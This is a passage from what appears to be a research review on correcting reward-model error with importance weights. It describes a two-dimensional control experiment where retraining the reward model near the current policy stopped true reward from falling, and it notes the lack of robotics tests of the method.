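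With standard training, the true reward rose, then fell as the policy moved to regions where the first reward model was inaccurate. Retraining the reward model with weights after every 200,000 samples made it more accurate near the current policy, and the policy came close to the best achievable reward within three rounds. The weights explain the improvement more convincingly here than in the language experiments, because they were far from equal and the reward model was clearly misspecified. But the task has only two dimensions and a single state, so it doesn't test whether a developer can estimate the ratio from camera frames.

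None of the studies discussed so far tests weights from an estimated state ratio on a reward model for a robot or another control task. Spencer and colleagues weight an expert's actions to train a policy, and Hishinuma and Senda weight logged transitions to train a model of the environment. Relevant tests may exist elsewhere in the robotics literature. A convincing test would retrain the reward model with and without weights, then compare the two on newly labeled frames from the policy's own runs.
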